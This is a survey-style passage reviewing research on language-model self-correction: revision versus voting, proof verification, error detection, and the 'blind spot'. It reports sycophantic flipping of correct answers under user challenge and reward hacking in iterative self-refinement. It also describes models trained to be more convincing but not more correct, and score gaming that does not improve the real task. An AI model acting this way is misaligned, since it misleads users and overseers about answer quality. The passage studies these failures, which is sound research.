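The study did not include a self-consistency baseline. Each revised BBEH or HLE answer took three model calls, and a vote among three independent answers might have done as well or better. The results therefore show that revision improved on the first answers, but not that it was a good use of the extra computation.

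In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) generated eight solutions to each maths problem, put each one through four rounds of rewriting, critique and correction, and then took a vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this was 81.6% accurate, compared with 79.0% for a vote among eight unrevised solutions. But each revised solution took 13 calls to the model, so the method used 104 calls per problem, while the plain vote used eight.

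Two months later, *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) compared revision with plain voting using the same amount of computation for each. Its new method revises a solution until the model returns it unchanged, then uses the remaining computation for a fresh attempt. With the same 7-billion-weight model, this method tied with plain voting on three of five maths benchmarks and scored up to 7.3 points lower on the other two. The other revision methods tested were less accurate. Revision improved individual solutions by only 0.5 to 2.4 points, while plain voting could collect about six times as many votes with the same computation.

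Revision was faster than voting. The new method can check unchanged text in large blocks, and on a sample of MATH500 problems it took a median of 78.5 seconds, compared with 176.5 seconds for voting, with equal accuracy.

Answer formats can also distort the results, a problem the 2023 critique did not cover. Tests usually rely on a program to find the final answer in the model's text, and count the answer as wrong if the program can't find it. If the model runs out of space or doesn't use the required format, a second pass can raise its score without changing the reasoning. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports this effect in two large models. Revision appeared to raise the accuracy of one of them, Hy3, by 8 points on GSM8K and by 27.5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But there was no gain on the questions where the program could read both the first and revised answers. The program could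 not read 28% of first answers on GSM8K and 49% on MMLU. These were exploratory tests on 200 questions or fewer, but they show that a large apparent gain can come entirely from the format.

### Is a revised answer more than a second attempt?

*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared how models and people revise answers. Both were shown a task again with an earlier answer, which they could keep or change. On four-option maths questions, people without special expertise improved from 83.0% to 88.0% on average. Four of the five main models got slightly worse, while the fifth, DeepSeek-R1, improved from 94.8% to 95.3%. When the task was to guess a film review's star rating, people's errors shrank but all five models' errors grew. In a further test on newer models, a second pass lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.21% to 83.14%.

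The researchers also compared revised answers with answers the models wrote from scratch. Over ten repeated runs of the maths questions, revision was not significantly better for any model, and it was slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This comparison is some of the best evidence against plain self-review because it tests whether seeing the first answer helps more than just trying again.

Tao and colleagues use information theory to explain the result. They argue that reading its own answer gives a model no new information about the right one, so it does not reduce the model's uncertainty. Huang and colleagues made a similar argument in 2023.

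That argument would also imply that the people in the experiment couldn't improve, since they had no new information either, but they did. A model can also lack the result of a search or long calculation it hasn't finished, and checking a proposed answer can bring it closer to that result. Stav and colleagues' SAT results are the clearest sign that models can use a second pass in this way, although a simple program could check those assignments with very little computation.

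The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Tao and colleagues used multiple-choice questions and a task that calls for an impression of a text, both of which give the model little to check in its first answer. Neither study establishes how the newest models behave, and as of December 2026, researchers do not seem to have published any accuracy test of plain self-review on the GPT-6, Claude 5 or Gemini 4 models.

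### Repeated checking of Olympiad proofs

The most impressive results for self-review come from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school students in which each of six problems requires a full proof. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had one model write, check and repair its own proofs, with no tools or web search. It worked in these steps:

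- The model writes a proof, then reviews and improves it.
- With a different prompt, it acts as a strict grader. It lists every error and every gap in the argument but does not try to fix them.
- It can review this list and delete complaints that are mistaken.
- It revises the proof, and the checking starts again.
- The software accepts a proof only after it has passed the check five times, and rejects one that keeps having serious faults.

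The researchers ran this procedure with Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5, and report that each model solved five of the six problems from 2025, and all three failed on the sixth. For comparison, they cite tests by MathArena, which evaluates models on recent contests. Each model in those tests wrote 32 solutions per problem and picked the best for human graders. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%.

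The comparison did not control for computation. Huang and Yang ran their procedure "some number of times" for each problem, and they do not report the number or the total computation. They offer the published proofs as evidence that the solutions are correct, so the two sets of results were not graded the same way either.

An independent test supports the claim that the procedure helps. MathArena ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students that took place after the code's release. The procedure scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone, but it again used more computation. Huang and Yang note that Gemini almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens on the first attempt, so part of the benefit of a review was that it gave the model more tokens to continue its reasoning.

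Olympiad proofs suit self-review because a reader can check each step, and because first attempts usually fail, so there are few good proofs to spoil. The five-pass rule also protects a good proof once the model has found it. None of this applies when a user asks a model to check its answer to a question it would normally get right.

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, compare revision and fresh attempts more closely. They used NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and two versions of it with extra training in writing and judging proofs. After 128 attempts at each of 30 practice problems, one of the versions with extra training had an accepted proof for 7. A round of 128 revisions raised this to 12. In a separate experiment with the same version, going from 128 to 256 fresh attempts raised the number only from 13 to 14. These results favour revision, but the second experiment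 used a more lenient rule for accepting proofs, and the number of attempts leaves out the large amount of computation needed to write critiques.

The full system scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 IMO, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It solved four problems completely. Three of those proofs came from the first round, in which the models wrote 384 independent attempts per problem and checked them all, and the fourth came from a revision. In this contest, then, the models' ability to recognise good proofs mattered more than their ability to revise.

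Other systems did better on the same problems. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that a procedure of solving, reviewing and verifying got all six right when the problems were written in a formal language, both with GPT-5.6 Sol and with the open model Kimi K3. In *AutoFyn Technical Report*, Hasan, Schaffield and colleagues (2026) compared their own review-and-revise system with each developer's standard coding agent. Their system scored 11.3 points higher out of 42 with GLM 5.2, but only 2.0 points higher with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, which had less room to improve. It also searched for counterexamples and checked algebra with software, and the comparison did not give both systems the same budget.

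Repeated checking can miss an error if all the checkers make the same mistake. For the 2026 contest, both Moshkov and colleagues' own verifier and a separate jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 estimated the system's score at about 32 points. The official score was 30, and the difference came entirely from two problems on which human graders gave one point each. On the practice problems, the system accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. One of the other two received zero because a counterexample showed that its answer was wrong. The three versions of Nemotron had each judged that proof eight times, and all 24 judgments gave it full marks.

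## Why do models miss their own errors and change correct answers?

To correct a wrong answer deliberately, a model has to detect that something is wrong, locate the error and fix it. The fix rate does not show which step failed. A model can also report an error in a correct answer, and acting on that report may make the answer wrong.

### Finding an error and fixing it

Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and fixing them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. Google's PaLM 2 wrote step-by-step solutions to five kinds of problem, such as sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects that change places. Annotators marked the first mistake in each solution for four kinds of problem, and a program did most of this work for the fifth. The annotators had no special expertise, but they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

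Language models did much worse. To score, a model had to name the step with the first mistake or correctly report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% when it judged one step at a time and 39.8% when it judged the whole solution at once. PaLM 2 stayed below 25% on solutions it wrote itself.

Judging each step separately also made models object to more solutions that had no mistakes. Small error rates add up over many steps, so a model that wrongly objects to 5% of correct steps would find fault with about 40% of flawless ten-step solutions.

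To test whether PaLM 2 could repair a mistake when given its location, the researchers kept the earlier steps and had the model write a different version of the faulty step, then finish the solution from there. As a control, they restarted solutions from a random step. Some solutions had reached the right answer despite a faulty step, so restarting them could make the answer wrong.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers broken, true location | Right answers broken, random location |
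|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Restarting from the mistake's true location fixed 1.7 to 3.5 times as many wrong answers as restarting from a random one. Tyen and colleagues concluded that finding mistakes is the main bottleneck. But PaLM 2 still failed to fix more than half of the wrong answers on every task. The test also didn't require the model to work out what was wrong with the faulty step, because the software discarded it.

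*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models also struggled to find the mistakes in maths solutions, even when given the reference solution.

A model can also be better at recognising its errors without being better at fixing them. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong answers as wrong but fixed only 26.8%. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and fixed 29.1%, so it must have fixed many errors simply by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5's 81.5% doesn't necessarily show skill at spotting errors, because the test covered only wrong answers and a model that rejected every answer would have scored 100%.

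The same experiment gave models hints about where their errors were. The hints lowered the fix rate to 15.5% for GPT-3.5 and 12.8% for Claude. DeepSeek's fixes rose from 5 to 8 out of 30, although the paper's text describes the hints as harmful to all three models. The models generated the hints themselves, and many were probably wrong, so this does not contradict Tyen and colleagues' result with true error locations.

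### Recognising the better answer

A model's critique may miss an error that the model could have recognised. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI proposed comparing how well a model writes, judges and critiques answers. Their measurements suggested that even large models can have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques.

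*SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models judge answers better than they write them, without asking for a critique. A model wrote several answers to a question and then picked the best one. If models are better at judging, that pick should beat a random choice from the same answers. In 54 of 56 tests, covering maths, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions, it was not significantly better. Llama-2-70B was one of the exceptions, scoring 56.4% on trivia with its own picks and 53.2% with random choice. On the same questions, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 scored 20.2% with its own picks and 37.1% with random choice.

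This test leaves little room for improvement, since choosing can help only when the answers include both right and wrong ones. The models are also old; the newest is from 2024. Training models to judge answers has since made a large difference on some tasks. The Nemotron system reached the gold-medal score at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad mainly by picking good proofs out of hundreds of attempts.

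### The same error in the user's message

A model that leaves an error uncorrected may lack the knowledge to correct it, or may have the knowledge and not use it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tried to separate these explanations by inserting the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own turn. In one example, the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the inserted answer was 3. The model replied that the sum is 2 when the error was in the user's message, but ended its turn without correcting the error when it was in its own turn.

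Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

blind spot = 1 − A_own / A_user

A_own is the share of questions the model answers correctly despite an error in its own turn, and A_user is the share it answers correctly when the same error is in the user's message. A blind spot of 0 means the error's position makes no difference, and 1 means the model corrects none of the errors in its own turn. If A_user is 0, Tsui sets the blind spot to 0.

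The benchmark has three datasets. SCLI5 pairs trivial questions about numbers and letters with wrong answers. For GSM8K-SC, GPT-4.1 added reasoning errors to solutions of school maths problems. PRM800K-SC uses faulty solutions that a language model wrote when attempting harder maths problems. The table gives the average accuracy of 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering.

| Dataset | Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's turn | Error in model's turn, then "Wait" |
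|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 286 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 1,313 | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 448 | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

For GSM8K-SC, these averages give a blind spot of 1 − 18.3/88.1, or 79%. Tsui calculated the blind spot for each model and dataset, and the average was 64.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, which Tsui tested separately, averaged 41.4%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the open models' blind spot by 89.3% without any training.

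Tsui traces the problem to fine-tuning data. Words such as "Wait" and "However" are absent from most examples in five common instruction datasets. In two large collections of text written by reasoning models, the median example contains 30 such words in one collection and 170 in the other. When Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these collections, its blind spot shrank by 76.0%.

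The formula makes this improvement look somewhat larger than it was. On GSM8K-SC, accuracy rose from 1.9% to 36.3% when the error was in the model's own turn, but it fell from 65.2% to 55.6% when the error was in the user's message, and that fall also lowers the blind spot.

A further experiment changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. Tsui measured how they differ between an error in the model's turn and one in the user's message, then shifted them towards those for the user's message. On GSM8K-SC, a moderate shift raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random shift of the same size had no effect. The model's representation of who is speaking therefore affects whether it corrects the error, though this shift closed well under half of the gap.

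### Is the ability there but unused?

When a model misses a planted error, it is often able to produce the correct answer. A model that corrects "1 + 1 = 3" in a user's message can plainly do the sum. But the error's position in the conversation also differs between the two cases. The model has to reply to a user's message and can work the problem out again, whereas after "The answer is 3." in its own turn, it may be most likely to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effect of the speaker's role from that of the position in the conversation. "Wait" may help largely because it keeps the model writing.

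Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary self-correction in *The Self-Correction Illusion* by explicitly asking models to check reasoning that contained a planted error. In some runs, the software also repeated the wrong claim, labelled as a user message, a tool's output or a stored memory. In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of these labels made the model significantly more likely to name and reject the claim, by 23 to 93 percentage points. On maths, the share of problems where Claude Sonnet 4 did so rose from 53.3% to 93.3%. Each combination had only 30 problems.

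Repeating the claim also showed the model where to look, which Tyen and colleagues had already found useful. In a follow-up on Qwen2.5-72B, brackets and other markings without a role label produced part of the increase, and adding the role label raised it further. Relabelling also did not improve final answers, because models often worked out the right answer without mentioning the error. In some cases where a model seems to have missed an error, it has therefore noticed the error but not reported it.

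The evidence that models have an unused ability to correct errors is weakest for errors they make themselves. Tsui collected errors that three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters had made and left uncorrected, then presented them as the user's. The models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, depending on the model and the source of the problems. The 14 models tested earlier had corrected an average of between 62% and 91% of errors planted in the user's message.

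The gap makes sense because planted errors are often in problems that a model can solve, while its natural errors are concentrated in problems it finds hard. Tsui treats the 4.3% to 10.8% as a minimum for errors that the models had the knowledge to catch, though some of those corrections may have been lucky second attempts. Changing the speaker did not fix the rest, which could reflect missing knowledge or some other obstacle. For small models at least, most natural errors look more like gaps in ability than like the blind spot. Tsui did not run this test on larger models, which may differ.

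### A mathematical theory of the blind spot

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose that a model misses its own errors when their effects fail to fade as it writes. They describe the model's internal state h as passing from one token to the next:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + f(hₜ₋₁, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Each token multiplies a small disturbance to the state by Jₜ = I + ∂f/∂hₜ₋₁, where I is the identity matrix and the derivative measures how the update responds to the disturbance. The product of these matrices over T tokens is a matrix F. Under repeated multiplication by F, disturbances eventually fade if and only if its spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue, is below 1. The main theorem states that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1, because an error that persists pulls later predictions into agreement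 with it.

The listed assumptions are that f is differentiable, the factors Jₜ are limited in size and the largest eigenvalue is unique. The equation itself is harder to accept. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each token's state starts from that token, not from the previous token's final state, and draws on earlier tokens through attention. The proof also treats the model's own error as a disturbance to h and the user's error as text, whereas Tsui inserted both as text. The theory therefore does not explain the experiment it was meant to explain.

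The paper also contradicts itself about when a word such as "Wait" triggers correction. It states that the word's strength κ, a number from 0 to 1, must be greater than (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 1.2, this threshold is −0.09, so even a word with no effect would trigger correction. The proof derives the opposite condition, that κ must be below the threshold, which no word could meet. Petrova and Vejsiu report that their predictions matched measured blind spots with a typical error of 3.2%, but this does not make the argument valid.

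### Objections to correct work

A model that objects more readily catches more errors but also rejects more correct work. In *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026), models checked maths solutions that people had already marked as right or wrong.

| Model | Wrong solutions flagged | Correct solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 90.8% | 18.5% |
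| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 90.1% | 23.2% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 96.9% | 69.1% |

Ministral caught the most errors but also objected to more than two-thirds of the correct solutions. One of the researchers read 50 of these objections and judged 41 to be wrong. In one of them, the model confirmed that a calculation was correct and then called its "unit isolation" illogical.

Even the best of these checkers would object mostly to correct answers if the model it checked were accurate. If 950 of 1,000 answers were right and Qwen3.6-27B flagged answers at the rates in the table, it would flag about 45 of the 50 wrong answers and 176 of the right ones, so about four out of five objections would be mistaken. Letting the two Qwen models reason before judging reduced their false-alarm rates to about 6%.

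How readily a model objects also depends on what else is in the prompt. Mazaheri and Mazaheri had each model check and repair a solution to a different problem, then left that exchange in the prompt. The exchange reduced false alarms in all 15 combinations of model and wording, by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with unrelated text of the same length. The repaired solutions came from a benchmark, so the reduction was not caused by the models fixing their own mistakes.

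The models had become more lenient but not measurably better at telling right solutions from wrong ones. They also caught slightly fewer errors, by 0.3 to 1.6 points with the original wording. Gemma 4 31B, which the researchers had excluded because its judgments barely responded to changes in framing, instead raised slightly more false alarms. For the models that became more lenient, a revision loop that keeps earlier rounds in the prompt may change how strict the next check is.

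### What "Are you sure?" does to an answer

Asking a model to review its answer can also make it abandon a correct one. *Are You Sure?* (Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues, 2023) describes the FlipFlop experiment, in which a simulated user challenged ten models' answers to classification questions. The models changed 46% of their answers, and accuracy fell by 17 percentage points on average.

The changes were not entirely random, since GPT-4 gave up 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones. It still lost 6.4 points because it had so many more right answers. The wording of the challenge also mattered a great deal. "Are you sure?" lowered the ten models' scores by 8.1 points on average, while "I don't think so, are you sure?" lowered them by 22.9. Open disagreement therefore did more damage than a doubtful question, even without credentials. A similar challenge that added a claim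 to hold a PhD in linguistics lowered scores by 17.9 points.

Newer models vary widely in how they respond to challenges. In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) asked four models 200 maths and reasoning questions, then tested two follow-up challenges on the same first answers.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": fixed / broken | Right after | "You are wrong!": fixed / broken | Right after |
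|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 / 2 | 174 | 11 / 14 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 / 72 | 67 | 11 / 30 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 / 9 | 132 | 11 / 93 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 / 6 | 79 | 18 / 14 | 77 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 withstood the question but lost 71% of its right answers when the user said it was wrong. GPT-5.2 had the reverse pattern and lost 54% of its right answers to the question alone. That result is hard to reconcile with Tao and colleagues' test, in which GPT-5.2 lost only about a point when it saw a maths problem again with an earlier answer. The difference may come from the wording or from the amount of reasoning each model did, which Saadat and Nemzer do not report. Gemini 3 Pro's results show that a model can check its answer when challenged without treating the challenge as proof of a mistake.

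Training on human preferences is one possible cause of such deference, which researchers call sycophancy. Saadat and Nemzer cite work by Sharma and colleagues (2023), who found that people and reward models sometimes preferred an agreeable wrong answer to a correct one. But preference training cannot be the whole cause, because Laban and colleagues found the effect in models trained with RLHF and in models trained without it. Laban and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B on artificial conversations that contained challenges, which reduced its loss of accuracy by about 60%.

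Deferring to a challenge can also be reasonable in ordinary conversation. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and users challenge half of its wrong answers but only 5% of its right ones. Out of 1,000 answers, they would challenge 100 wrong ones and 40 right ones, so a challenged answer would be wrong 71% of the time. In these experiments, the challenge follows every answer, so it isn't evidence of an error, but a model that has learned the everyday pattern will still react to it.

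To reduce this social cue, *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran et al., 2026) challenged models with arguments instead of expressions of doubt. Each model first wrote a case for a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. In a new session, it answered the question normally and, if it was right, read the argument and answered again. With reasoning modes off, seven models abandoned between 17.5% and 97.3% of their correct answers, with GPT-5.1 at 23.4%. When the argument was ten sentences long instead of one, the two smaller Qwen3.5 models abandoned correct answers about 10 percentage points more often. The three steadiest models, including GPT-5.1, did so 3 to 4 points less often, a difference that could be due to chance.

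Every model abandoned its answer more often when told that it had written the argument itself in an earlier session. The average rate rose from 48.7% to 55.7%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-4B rose from 64.3% to 83.0%. This fits the idea that models are less critical of text presented as their own. But labels do not always have this effect. Mazaheri and Mazaheri found that checkers raised about as many false alarms when told that they would repair the solution themselves as when told that another model would. Within the Qwen3.5 family, model size made a larger difference than the label. Without the label, the share of abandoned answers fell from 64.3% with 4 billion weights to 39.3% with 9 billion and 17.5% with 35 billion.

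## When does a revision only reword the answer?

A revision is a rewording if it changes the text but keeps the error or the final answer. For example, a model asked to improve a wrong solution may rephrase it, reorder its steps or explain them at greater length, then reach the same result. Fix and break rates don't reveal rewordings, because a reworded wrong answer counts as wrong to wrong, as do answers the model left unchanged and answers in which it replaced one mistake with another.

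### How to measure rewording

The simplest measure of a revision is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into another. It can expose a model that has learned in training to make only tiny edits, but it does not show whether the meaning changed. Adding "not" to a sentence is a single edit that reverses it, while a paraphrase can replace almost every word and keep the meaning. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026), a survey of research on text revision, adds that edit-distance methods also handle moved text badly. Many researchers in that field therefore separate surface edits, such as corrected grammar, from edits that change the meaning, such as a corrected fact, though someone still has to decide which kind each edit is.

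Another approach is to classify the fault in the first answer and check whether the revised answer has the same kind of fault. The result depends on how broad the categories are. If "arithmetic error" is one category, a revision that fixes one miscalculation and makes another will seem to repeat the fault. When one kind of fault is very common, some revisions will also repeat it by chance.

Researchers can also compare the score a model gives its own revision with a score from people or a program. If only the model's score rises, the revision probably fits the model's scoring bias without improving the answer. A growing gap between the two scores matters more than a large one because, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a judge who adds the same amount to every score still ranks the answers correctly. Ordinary judging errors can also look like self-preference.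 *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reports that accounting for these errors removed nearly 99% of the measured self-preference on MATH500, although a clear preference remained on MMLU.

### Higher scores for the same mistakes

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, used the score gap to study GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini and three smaller open models. The models translated sentences from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo into English, and also did constrained writing and maths tasks. Each model judged and revised its own answers for up to ten rounds.

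For answer i, let xᵢ be the model's own score minus the true quality. The researchers calculated two statistics:

bias = (x₁ + … + xₙ) / n

distance skewness = 1 − Σ|xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σ|xᵢ + xⱼ|, summed over every pair of answers i and j

Bias is positive when the model overrates its answers on average. Distance skewness is 0 when the overestimates and underestimates mirror each other, and 1 when every error has the same size and direction. Suppose a model scores three translations one point too high and a fourth three points too low. The bias is 0, but the skewness is 1 − 24/36, or about 0.33, because the model overrated most of the translations.

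Each translation lost one point for each minor error and five for each major one, with a minimum score of −25. The table shows average scores for translations from Yoruba before revision and after ten rounds. The human scores come from one graduate student, who compared 50 translations with a reference.

| Model | Model's own score | Human score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −6.92 → −0.52 | −15.0 → −15.1 | 8.1 → 14.6 |
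| GPT-3.5 | −2.61 → −0.03 | −22.2 → −21.9 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −8.92 → −0.72 | −17.3 → −18.3 | 8.4 → 17.6 |

By the end, all three models rated their translations as nearly error-free, while the human scores had barely changed or fallen. An automatic comparison with the reference translations also showed no real improvement.

In one case, a Yoruba sentence described mice that used to be diabetic and no longer were. GPT-4 translated it as saying that four rats without diabetes had developed it. Its first revision changed "At this point" to "Currently", and its second changed that to "Presently", but neither corrected the error. The score GPT-4 gave its own translation rose from −11 to −10 and then to 0, while the human score went from −11 to −12 and back to −11.

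Part of the growing gap comes from the design of the loop, which kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version. The model's own score could never fall, and the loop would keep a revision that the model overrated by chance. This rule would cause some score inflation even if the model made only random errors in judging.

In a further test outside the loop, a separate system translated 100 Yoruba sentences, and the models paraphrased the translations in their own style without trying to improve them. The paraphrased translations were less accurate, yet all three models' bias increased. GPT-4 and Gemini had underrated the translations before paraphrasing them.

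By an automatic measure, the revisions made all three models' English more fluent and easier to understand, but the prompt had asked them to fix translation errors. Revision helped somewhat in constrained writing, where the share of GPT-3.5's texts that contained every required word rose from about 2% to 20% by the fifth round, then stalled. In maths, the bias grew as the models revised.

Newer models do not all favour their own work. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own text, nine were biased against it and three showed almost no bias. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) offered four mid-sized models edits that a program had confirmed as valid fixes. The models rejected 15.3% of fixes to their own drafts, while models that had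 not written the drafts rejected 20.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Authorship therefore seems to matter little when the requirement is clear and someone else supplies the fix.

### The same kind of fault in a new answer

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions that psychologists use. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but the tempting answer is 10. Each new question needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right one, and the models could not copy questions from existing versions of the test.

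Three language models marked the questions. The software told each model which of its questions had failed, and the model explained why, wrote itself some advice and tried again.

| Task | Valid at first | Valid after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Invent new trick questions | 17.2% | 28.1% |
| Find trick questions from outside the test | 28.9% | 60.2% |
| Both | 23.0% | 44.1% |

As with oracle labels, the models revised only their failures, so the pass rate could not fall. A retry without advice did about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice, which suggests that much of the gain came from the extra attempt.

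When a new attempt failed, it had the same kind of fault as the previous attempt 85.4% of the time. A few faults were so common that random draws from the same mix would have matched 74.7% of the time, but the difference of 10.7 points is too large to be due to chance. In one session, o4-mini chose a riddle about lily pads and wrongly reasoned that it was not part of the test. On the second attempt, the model defended the choice and submitted the riddle again.

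Reasoning models had no advantage over other models. Weatherhead and colleagues report that the pass rate rose by 3.6 points for reasoning models and 11.1 points for the others, but these figures do not match the paper's results for each model, which give an average gain of about 21.6 points for both groups.

A checklist can show more precisely which faults remain. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in law, maths, the humanities and other fields. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist of about ten. Over five turns without guidance, no model's pass rate rose by more than 2.6 points. DeepSeek-R1's first revision turned 1.4% of its results from wrong to right and 2.6% from right to wrong, while 53.3% stayed wrong. Its reasoning became about 70% shorter over the turns, and in one example the model mostly confirmed its earlier solution.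 Reasoning models can also do this while writing a single answer.

The checklist cannot separate rewording from giving up, because the models could stop revising, and most did after three or four turns. To identify a rewording, a researcher also has to check that the text changed.

### When the writer and the judge drift away from readers

Reward hacking means raising a score without getting better at what the score is supposed to measure. It usually happens in training, but *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) found it during revision, with no change to the model's weights. In each run, a single model, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, both judged and rewrote one of 23 college application essays for five rounds. Three human readers scored each essay using the same criteria as the model, and no reader saw two versions from the same run.

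GPT-3.5's scores for its own essays rose well above the human readers' scores, which fell in the last round. The readers clearly agreed with GPT-3.5 only about grammar and punctuation, which kept improving. They saw depth, detail and style either level off or decline after the first round. GPT-4 also overrated its essays, but by less, and the human scores for them rose in the later rounds.

The drift depended on the writer and the judge seeing the same earlier rounds. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores was no longer statistically significant. The gap was larger when both saw three rounds than when both saw one. A separate GPT-3.5 judge that saw only the current essay also gave scores close to the human scores, so using the same model in both roles was not enough to cause the drift. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared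 history leads the writer and the judge to misread the criteria in the same way.

Later tests confirm that earlier rounds can affect a judge, but they don't always make it more generous. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, told judges that a text was a revision and gave them a low, randomly chosen score from an earlier round. Seven of eight models then scored the same text lower, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its score by 0.7 points on a scale of 0 to 5. The experiment did not include high earlier scores, which might have the opposite effect.

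In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 programs, documents and scripts. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. That was not clearly better than a single review in the original session, which scored 27.1%. A second review in the original session scored 21.7%.

Training a model on its own judgments can produce a much larger gap. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a small Qwen3 model to write GSM8K answers that it would itself accept. The share it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. Judges from other model families also accepted more of the wrong answers after training. Zhou had suppressed the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. In a test where the model reasoned step by step and made fewer mistakes, the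 gap was only 8.6 points.

Similar problems occur in practice. Wahi describes a production system in which a new prompt copied the judge's preferred vocabulary. The judge then passed 80.0% of the system's explanations, up from 23.1%, but the system became no more precise at identifying defects. An earlier version of *SpecBench* (2026) reports that 73.8% of attempts to speed up GPU code raised the score on an easy-to-run test without improving the real task.

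### When a rewording is the improvement

A user who asks for a warmer email or a clearer paragraph wants different wording with the same meaning. For such a request, the better fluency in Xu and colleagues' study and the better grammar in Pan and colleagues' essays would count as success. *APRES* (2026) describes a system that revises scientific papers but can improve only their presentation, because it cannot rerun the experiments.

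With these requests, the model may change too much. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had three models revise 86 student essays. Even when prompted only to correct grammar, the models significantly changed the meaning. One student had written that the advantages of self-driving cars do not outweigh the drawbacks. In its "grammar edit", Claude Haiku wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits.

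Better presentation can also mislead a judge who treats it as a sign of better content. *Review Arcade* (2026) reports that superficial automated edits raised a model reviewer's overall score for 36% of papers. In *Style over Substance?* (2026), a more confident tone raised the scores from GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 but lowered those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All six model reviewers gave lower scores to papers rewritten in a hesitant tone.

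### One wrong solution, revised in two ways

Suppose a model answers the bat-and-ball question incorrectly and then revises its solution.

| Version | Solution |
|---|---|
| First answer | The bat costs $1.00 more, so the ball costs $1.10 − $1.00 = $0.10. |
| Cosmetic revision | Start with the total of $1.10. Taking away the difference in price, $1.00, leaves $0.10 for the ball. |
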